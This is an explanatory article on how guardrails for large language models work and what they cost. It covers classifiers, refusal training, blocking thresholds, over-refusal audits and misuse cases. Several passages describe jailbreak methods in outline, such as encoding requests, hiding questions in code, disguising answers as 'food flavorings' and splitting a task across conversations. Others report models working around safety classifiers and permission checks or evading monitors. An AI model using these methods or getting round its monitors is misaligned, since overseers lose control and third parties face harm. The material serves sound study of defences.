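# Safety Guardrails and the Breadth of Deployment of Large Language Models

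## What guardrails are and what broad deployment means

A guardrail is any measure that restricts what a deployed AI model will do, or for whom. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, have guardrails because a model that can answer almost any question can also give answers that help people do serious harm. But guardrails also stop some harmless work, take computing power and staff, and keep some people from using a model for what they want.

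### One model, many uses

A large language model is a program that has learned to handle language from an enormous quantity of text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) when its predictions are wrong. The examples come from across the internet and cover law, medicine, program code and much else, so the model picks up patterns from all of these at once without anyone writing down the rules of each field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises the research for governments, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Few organisations can afford that, so a hospital, law office or ministry that wants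 such a system will usually build on a model that somebody else has trained.

Customers' comments on Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2026, illustrate the range of uses for one model. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the payments company Stripe used it to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Another customer's lawyers compared its contract edits blind with those of the model they already had, and found them as good or better every time. Anthropic, which sells the model, chose the testimonials, but they come from software, law, finance and physics.

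The same generality makes the dangerous abilities hard to remove. Much advanced work is dual use, meaning it can protect or harm. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer guardrails, on a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The model had to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and it did better than specialised protein models even though Anthropic had not trained it for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. How much it would help depends on the capability gain, which is what a model lets a person do beyond what other available tools, such as a search engine, already allow.

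### One request, several layers

Suppose a programmer asks a model to find the security holes in a web server's code, then to write a short program proving that one of them is exploitable. Both the server's owner and someone planning to break in would have good reason to want this.

Access rules determine who may use a model, and on what terms, before it receives any request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement on the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, in which the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. Access rules depend on what the developer knows about a user, such as their name, employer or past behaviour, and not on the content of the request. They fail when nobody has checked the relevant fact. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from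 using two of its models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

The request then goes to a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. On Fable 5, Anthropic treats requests to find security holes as ambiguous, and the classifier blocks them. Anthropic then passes the blocked request to an older, less capable model, which replies to the programmer. This arrangement is called a fallback. A classifier has only the text to work from and no independent information about the purpose behind it, so it sometimes blocks a harmless request (a false alarm) or lets a harmful one through (a miss). Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss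 fewer harmful ones, and calls this band of requests the safety margin.

If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse it. Developers train the model to do this after pre-training. Yung-Chen Tang, in an explainer for the Technical University of Munich, describes the two basic steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on selected examples of correct or safe answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to produce answers like those ranked highly. Most developers of leading models add adversarial training, in which they collect prompts that have drawn harmful answers from the model and train it to resist them.

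A model with this training can consider the whole conversation, including any reasons the user gives, but it cannot check those reasons, such as a claim by the programmer that the server's owner hired her to test it. In its system card (published safety documentation) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its models. Refusal training also works less reliably in unfamiliar conditions. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have found chatbots more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data.

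A further classifier screens the answer and can catch a dangerous reply to a question that looked innocent. Some classifiers instead examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. OpenAI added these to its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6, the model before Astra. Users can get past many of these checks by splitting a task into pieces. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch to start it, and a mechanic could plausibly ask either question. OpenAI wrote that it had improved its safeguards' handling of context across conversations for Astra, which suggests that screening each exchange separately was not enough.

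Developers monitor usage after the fact to find patterns over a longer period. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that operate across many requests. A developer who finds an attack can close the account or retrain a classifier, but by then the user has the answers. Monitoring also has drawbacks. Business customers must let Anthropic store their data for those 30 days, and Bengio and colleagues warn that enforcement against suspicious accounts can hinder legitimate safety research.

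Developers call this stacking of imperfect layers defence in depth. If, for example, three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if each layer also blocks two harmless requests in a hundred, again independently, together they block nearly six in a hundred. Real layers are not fully independent, because a disguise that gets a harmful request past a classifier may also get it past the model.

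Such a disguise is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's guardrails. People have written requests in Morse code, translated them into Swahili, or opened with a series of fake examples in which the model complies. Many current models resist these tricks, but one crowdsourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by severity. Minor ones reach only into the safety margin, narrow ones unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic thinks making any model fully immune is probably impossible, and it aims to make serious jailbreaks slow and expensive to find.

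All of this assumes that the model runs on computers the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer's access rules and monitoring do not come with the download, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use classifiers. Meta, for instance, publishes a separate classifier called Llama Guard 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on Meta's Llama 4 models, describes this classifier as part of a wider system of protections to put around the models.

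Released model weights keep their refusal training, but further training can undo it. Tang points out that this can happen by accident, because adapting a model to a specialised task may disturb its earlier safety training. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material before pre-training can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add later, though it may also remove some useful abilities. A developer cannot recall the weights once they are public, whatever safeguards it chose.

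### Four dimensions of breadth

Broad deployment can be broken down by who may use a model, for which tasks, at what level of capability, and with how much freedom to act unsupervised. It is usually measured by the number of users, which leaves out most of what guardrails change. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026. In some countries that was more than half the population, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below a tenth.

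A developer may limit a model to its own staff or to approved organisations, offer it to any paying customer, or release it for anyone with a suitable computer to run. People with access to a model may still be unable to use it for some tasks. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, whatever their purpose. Even when a task is allowed, users may not get the model's best work on it. OpenAI noted that Astra's published results on a test of hacking skill reflected access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, and not the version that ordinary users get.

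Freedom to act matters most for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser. A cautious operator may approve each step, or confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment where it cannot affect the outside world. Other products give agents much more freedom, such as OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI (2026) added to Astra's system card that September. Guardrails on an agent's freedom protect against the model's own conduct as well as the user's. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, though such incidents and a few related ones made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

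OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra's reasoning and actions to halt activity that appears unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then review the step and continue, but a task run through the API stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade these classifiers when testers pushed it to.

A guardrail can narrow one of these dimensions and widen another. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model in the same class as Fable 5, only to a limited group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), keep everyday coders from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. A tax lawyer who had no access to any model of this class in May could now use nearly all of Fable 5's abilities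 in her work. A virologist without special clearance could use Fable 5 for his correspondence, but only an older model for most of his virology.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for later versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the safeguards with allowing the company to offer Fable to all users, while organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work must apply. This is the company's own account of its decision, and outsiders cannot observe what it would have released without the safeguards.

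### Two disputed claims

The trade-off claim is that more guardrails mean less broad use, and vice versa. OpenAI partly accepts this. It told users that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. The release of Fable 5 fits the claim if one compares its permitted tasks with those of Mythos 5, but not well if one counts users.

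With a given classifier, fewer misses generally mean more false alarms, but a better classifier or a better-trained model can reduce both. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest that misuse and malfunctions may erode trust and so hold back adoption. If so, some guardrails would widen use even while blocking some of it.

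The timing claim is that the next few years will determine which safety measures the world ends up with. For this to be true, AI must advance fast enough to force the important choices soon, and those choices must last. The second condition is called lock-in, a state in which an early choice has become too hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The worry about entrenchment already assumes some lock-in. If early measures turn out to be easy to replace, mistaken ones will do less harm, and the next few years will seem less decisive.

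Some people want stronger safeguards first, with developers showing that their protections work before they spread a dangerous capability, because some harms are irreversible and so is the release of open weights. Others want wider use first. They put more weight on the treatments, repairs and discoveries that restrictions delay, and on what developers can learn only from real use. Many advocates of open-weight models take this view and argue that, without such models, poorer regions risk exclusion from AI's benefits. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI present guardrails as the means to broad release, so they reject the choice between safeguards first and wider use first. The claim about timing could support either side, because someone who expects early measures to last may want strict ones in place quickly or may fear that overly strict ones will persist.

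## Where to draw the line between allowed and blocked requests

People who want stronger safeguards first and people who want wider use first can disagree about how many requests the same safety classifier should block. Part of the disagreement is about how well the classifier works, which developers can measure. The rest is about how bad it is to allow a harmful request compared with blocking a harmless one, which no test of the classifier can settle.

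### When a block is worth its cost

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold the developer picks. Suppose for now that the score is an accurate probability of harm, p, so that 2% of requests scoring 0.02 are harmful. Let C_f be the loss from a false alarm and C_m the loss from a miss.

Blocking a request costs C_f if the request was harmless, which has probability 1 − p. Allowing it costs C_m if it was harmful, which has probability p. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice on average when

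p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f

and this rearranges to

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If blocking a harmless request is as bad as allowing a harmful one, the developer should block only requests that are more likely harmful than not. If allowing a harmful request is 999 times as bad, the developer should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though 999 in 1,000 requests at that threshold are harmless.

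The threshold for blocking depends only on the ratio of the harm from wrongly allowing a request to the harm from wrongly blocking one. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a study of filters that keep poisoned documents out of the material a model consults, uses the same kind of rule and calls the ratio a "governance input". Someone in charge has to choose it because it is not in the data. The study tries ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20, which correspond to thresholds of 50%, 17%, 9% and 5%. A ratio in the millions could be defensible for requests for help with a biological weapon.

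The harm from each kind of error also depends on the circumstances. A miss does little harm if the answer adds little to what the user can do, for example because a search engine gives the same answer. A false alarm does less harm if a fallback model answers instead, so a developer with a good fallback has reason to block more. It does more harm if the blocked user is a security team responding to an attack. The rule also adds up harms to different people, such as a student who loses an answer and a person whom a miss would endanger, and some people will object to trading one off against the other.

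*Ranking Is Not Deciding* identifies accurate probabilities as the assumption that fails in practice, because developers tune classifiers on data where harmful items are much more common than in real use. For a classifier tuned on a test set that is half harmful, a score of 50% means that the request's content is no evidence either way. If one real request in 100,000 is harmful, a request with that score also has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful.

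### A hundred harmful requests in ten million

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful ones. If the classifier's false-alarm rate is 0.38%, it also blocks about 38,000 harmless requests, so only 0.26% of its blocks are correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, and 1.9% of its blocks are correct.

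A share this low can still be acceptable. At the higher rate, the service turns away 384 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, and at the lower rate, about 51. If one miss does more damage than 384 false alarms, even the worse classifier is better than none. A miss seems likely to do that much damage if it gives someone detailed help with a nerve agent, but not if it produces a rude joke.

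A threshold can be better than having no classifier and still be worse than another threshold. Suppose both rates belong to a single classifier at two settings, and the looser setting detects 95 of the 100 harmful requests while the stricter one detects 99. The stricter setting stops four more harmful requests but blocks 33,000 more harmless ones, or 8,250 for each additional harmful request stopped. A developer who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should run the classifier, but at the looser setting.

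These shares are low mainly because harmful requests are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in programs that detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector scored an attacked run higher than a normal run 88% of the time. Yet when 2% of runs were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. Developers often test on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, which hides this problem. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, therefore recalculates the share of correct flags for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of items are harmful.

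A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on whose prompts it screens. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one large collection of harmless user prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. A rate published for one mix of prompts may therefore not hold for a chemistry department, whose mix will be different.

A rate per request also understates how often false alarms interrupt long tasks. If requests were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would interrupt about 4.9% of 100-request sessions (1 − 0.9995^100), and a rate of 0.38% would interrupt about 32%. Real requests are not independent, because people tend to stay on one subject, so false alarms cluster. A toxicologist may get several in an afternoon, while a tax lawyer may never get any.

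### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

Moving the threshold to let fewer harmful requests through also blocks more harmless ones, and moving it the other way does the opposite. A better classifier can reduce both errors, and its developer can choose how much to reduce each.

To tell which of two classifiers is better, one has to fix the rate of one kind of error and compare the rate of the other. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) does this for a classifier that reviews conversations, setting each competing system's threshold so that it flags at most 5% of safe items. At that limit, the new classifier catches 78.6% of harmful requests and the next best system catches 66.1%. F1, a common score that combines the two kinds of error, can hide large differences at the settings a real service would want. A DeepSeek model has an F1 of 88.5%, against 88.8% for the new classifier, but catches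 only 46.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit.

Instructing a model to be more cautious is a crude way to change its refusal threshold. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measures how often harmless prompts go unanswered under various safeguards. Without any effective safeguard, the model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. With an added instruction that primed it to refuse, it refused 39. A separate guard model and a classifier that reads the model's activations each brought the total number of unanswered prompts to 26.

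Developers choose thresholds in different ways. Some, including Anthropic for the classifiers described below, set a limit on false alarms and catch as many harmful requests as they can within it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a classifier of cyberattack requests whose threshold minimises a weighted sum of missed harmful requests and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Harmful cybersecurity requests look much like defensive ones, which are common and valuable.

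A third method, from *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), puts a statistical guarantee on the result. The developer first states a maximum risk and how confident they want to be of staying under it. They then test settings on data the classifier has not seen, and keep one only if it passes a statistical test. The guarantee weakens as later traffic departs from those data, and attackers have an incentive to make the two differ.

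Anthropic's earlier work on Constitutional Classifiers mostly improved classification. It later used classifiers much more strictly on Fable 5, deliberately setting a low threshold for blocking requests to create a safety margin.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

The first generation dates from early 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. They had a language model write many examples of each kind, then translated, reworded and disguised these in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier scores an answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

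Their prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count as a success. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

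Sharma and colleagues then extended the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. Refusals dropped to about 1.74% of traffic, with the same weapons topics. The new version also blocked more attacks in a sample of the participants' earlier attempts, which a looser threshold alone could not have achieved. However, nobody had designed attacks specifically against this version.

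A version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers that guarded only against chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the work, reports that this increase was not statistically significant. This version blocked over 95% of a set of artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a week-long public trial in February 2025, 339 experienced participants spent a total of roughly 3,700 hours, and one team found a universal jailbreak near the end.

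A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described two weaknesses in the old design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through a harmless-looking code file and have the model piece it together. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the classifier for answers found nothing suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run than the old system.

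They offset the extra computation by screening in two stages. First, a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, checks every exchange. This adds almost no computation because the model already produces those activations. When the probe's score is high, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether to block it. About 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage. A false alarm by the probe alone uses some extra computation but doesn't deny the user an answer, so the developer can set the first threshold low.

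Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their rebuilt version of the first generation. A "high-risk find" is an attack that drew useful answers to more than five of the target questions.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk finds per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
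| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Three figures for the final system's computation are in circulation, each relative to a different baseline. Cunningham and colleagues' "40x" saving is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Relative to the first generation, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the added computation as roughly 1% of that needed to run the guarded model, Claude Opus 4. The first generation's 23.7% was relative to a different guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

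The refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05%, which Anthropic compares to report an 87% drop, measure different things. The first is the rise in refused conversations with a classifier for chemical weapons only, while the second is the share of all queries that a classifier with a wider remit would have refused during December 2025. In the table's like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The 38,000 and 5,000 false alarms in the worked example therefore illustrate two possible settings and do not measure a year's progress. The 0.05% also includes any harmful queries that the system was right to refuse, though these are probably few.

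Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the first generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so the result is encouraging but may be partly due to chance. Expert testers outside the bounty programme used automated tools and much effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe.

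Work at Google DeepMind independently supports the two-stage idea. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a full language model. One such combination used the language model in about 8% of cases and had a lower error than the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. They also report a combination that outperformed the language model at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. But they warn that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting to the defence.

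### An audit of 21 open-weight models

Refusal training can produce the same two kinds of error as a classifier. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, measured both. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts to which it gives an unsafe answer. Other language models classified each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The results below are for four of the models on OR-Bench, a test made up mostly of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

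| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all the models, the correlation between the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance was close to zero (r = −0.032). Llama and DeepSeek appear to trade one off against the other in opposite directions, but Qwen did well on both measures, and Airavata, a model from India, did badly on both. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two rates are effectively independent, and that a high refusal rate is no evidence that a model is safe.

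Airavata alone is enough to establish the second conclusion. The first also depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the correlation in the audit's figures is about −0.4, meaning that models that refused more harmless prompts tended to answer fewer harmful ones. Measurement noise may also hide a relationship. Two judge models' scores were almost perfectly correlated for over-refusal (r = 0.990) but only weakly correlated for harmful compliance (r = 0.356). Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other.

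Even a true correlation of zero between models would not show that any one model can avoid the trade-off. A well-trained model might have 1% over-refusal and 4% harmful compliance at a permissive setting, and 5% and 1% at a strict one. A badly trained model might have 5% and 25% at its permissive setting, and 20% and 10% at its strict one. If the first developer picks the permissive setting and the second picks the strict one, an auditor will find that the model with more refusals also gives more harmful answers. Yet each developer can still reduce one error only by increasing the other. To measure that trade-off, a researcher would have to vary the strictness of one model and record both errors at each setting. A comparison between models can show that some are better than others on both errors, as Qwen was here.

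Other comparisons did find a strong link. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found that those rejecting more harmful prompts also rejected more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This result comes from a hard set of harmless prompts, each of which at least three leading models had already rejected. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated fresh prompts for 24 models and also found the two behaviours closely linked. Gemini 3 answered every harmless borderline question but handled only 55.5% of harmful prompts safely. Claude 3.5 handled 99.3% of the harmful prompts safely but refused about a third of the harmless ones. Claude 4.5 handled 93.2% of the harmful prompts safely and refused only about 3% of the harmless ones. These results do not prove that the trade-off is fixed, for the same reason that the audit does not prove its absence.

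Al Hasan and Biswas tested no frontier models. The largest model they tested has about 72 billion parameters, and they left out the closed models that most people use. They used only English prompts. Their figures describe how a group of freely available models behaves without additional classifiers.

Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. It seems that a group's name can set off a refusal, just as the word "kill" did when Llama-2 declined to explain how to stop a Python program.

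The audit's other demographic claim, that models in general protect disabled people less well, has weaker support. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of harmful prompts about mental disability, well above its rate for any other group. But the differences are tiny for most of the other models, and DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers least often on the mental disability prompts.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

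Many false alarms arise because it is often hard to tell from a question alone what the answer will contain. In the *Iris Content Guard* test, the same classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers, with the same limit on false alarms.

OpenAI has built this idea into training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) opens with two versions of a question about the electrical set-up for igniting a firework mixture from a distance that require the same facts to answer. OpenAI's o3, trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the technical-sounding version in full and flatly refused the blunter one. It had learned to react to the user's apparent intention, which rewording can disguise.

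Safe-completion training rewards the model for the content of its answer. One grader scores the answer's safety, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. A detailed and dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A plain refusal is safe but barely helpful, so its reward might be 0.1. A general explanation that omits the dangerous specifics and points to a legitimate source might get 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as the safety rules allow. OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illegal activity so that they depend on whether an answer would make harm materially easier, instead of whether the user is seeking forbidden advice.

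This adds a third option to the blocking rule, between answering and refusing. Suppose again that a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose also that a partial answer is a fifth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, and leaves a tenth of the harm that a full answer would do. The policy with the least expected harm is then to answer fully when the probability of harm is below about 0.02%, to answer partially up to about 0.8%, and to refuse above that. With only two options, the threshold was 0.1%. Partial answers therefore replace some refusals, giving those users something useful, but they also replace some full answers, as happened with the fireworks question. GPT-5, trained in the new way, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and withheld the specifics that o3 had supplied, which a licensed pyrotechnician would have preferred to get.

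Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in the kind of safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. On a four-point scale, its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts and more than one point more helpful on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with some safety advice a higher one. Human reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%, with similar safety.

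Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the drop cannot all be attributed to the method. On the same prompts, the controlled pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

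Another approach looks at the model's answer and requires no retraining. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) argue that request classifiers block requests the model would have handled safely on its own, with a warning or a refusal. Their system, for models that process both images and text, uses the model's internal state to predict whether the answer will be harmful, and intervenes only if it predicts harm. They report far fewer false alarms with about the same protection.

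In *RISA*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) check the model's first response before changing anything. They had found that a method for adjusting refusals could spoil responses that were already right. For example, it turned a proper refusal to plan a casino robbery into a step-by-step guide, and instructions for blowing up a balloon into a refusal. Their system can simply replace a harmful answer with a fixed refusal, but to correct an unnecessary refusal it has to prompt the same model again, and the model may still refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to make refusals more informative without changing which requests the model refuses.

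Judging answers also has weaknesses. The "food flavorings" attack showed that a harmful answer can look innocent when read without its question. Judging one answer at a time also doesn't stop a user who splits a task over many conversations.

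## How much harm guardrails prevent

To decide when to block a request, a developer needs to estimate how much harm would result from failing to block a harmful one, and so far developers have mostly guessed. They can count the requests they block, and with more work, testers can measure how much effort a guardrail adds for an attacker. But neither number measures the harm averted, which is the harm that would have happened without the guardrail minus the harm that happens with it.

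Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests about poisons, ten of them from people who mean to hurt someone. Of those ten, four reword their requests until one gets through, three get an answer from another company's model, and three give up. If each of the three who gave up would have had a 1% chance of carrying out an attack with the model's help, and no chance without it, the 1,000 blocks prevented an expected 0.03 attacks. The blocks may still be worthwhile if an attack could kill thousands of people. But the developer could not work out how much harm they prevented from the number of blocks or the hours that four people spent rewording.

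There is no public estimate of how many attacks guardrails have prevented. Such an estimate would be hard to make because people who give up on an attack rarely disclose it. Researchers can still study what blocked users do next, how hard guardrails are to break, and how much help a model would have given without them.

### Blocked requests and banned accounts

According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), about two thirds of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The share of accounts Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second.

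These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught. The number of bans can rise because misuse grows or because detection improves. Anthropic picked these accounts because it had enough detail to analyse them, so they may not be typical. Anthropic does not estimate how many break-ins the bans prevented.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a lot of harm that guardrails failed to prevent. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used Claude in an attack that took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A suspected Russian espionage group also used Claude in an operation that copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

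Almost all the cases involved Anthropic's weaker models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and it says those models' safeguards greatly reduce what attackers can do with them. This is consistent with strong guardrails working, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended, and attackers who were already succeeding with weaker models had little reason to switch to a stricter one.

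Anthropic's biology cases are more useful here because they follow some users after a block. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer its models. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. The classifier blocked every exchange about the original application, but the research continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm.

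A second researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. All of them went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. This is the report's best example of a guardrail reducing the help someone received, although the estimate is Anthropic's own.

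Other projects got past the classifiers. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research into how the family of viruses that includes smallpox disables the immune system. The application described weakening a virus, so the classifier allowed it. Two projects on toxins also went ahead mostly unhindered. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, but the people working on the toxins were trained scientists developing new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

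A ban can also come too late. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work across sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

### The cost of breaking a guardrail

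The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests guardrails by trying to break them, and it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. But the effort required to jailbreak a system has risen steeply in some cases. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to get biological misuse answers from the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

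AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to find a jailbreak, but for a team of professionals, seven hours is one working day. If the person who finds a jailbreak posts it online, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes it. Protection therefore depends on how quickly the developer fixes a jailbreak as well as how long it takes to find.

Developers sometimes fix more than the single weakness that testers find. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the company's classifiers. Anthropic redesigned the system to deal with the whole class of attack, so anyone relying on a similar method would have had to find a new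 one.

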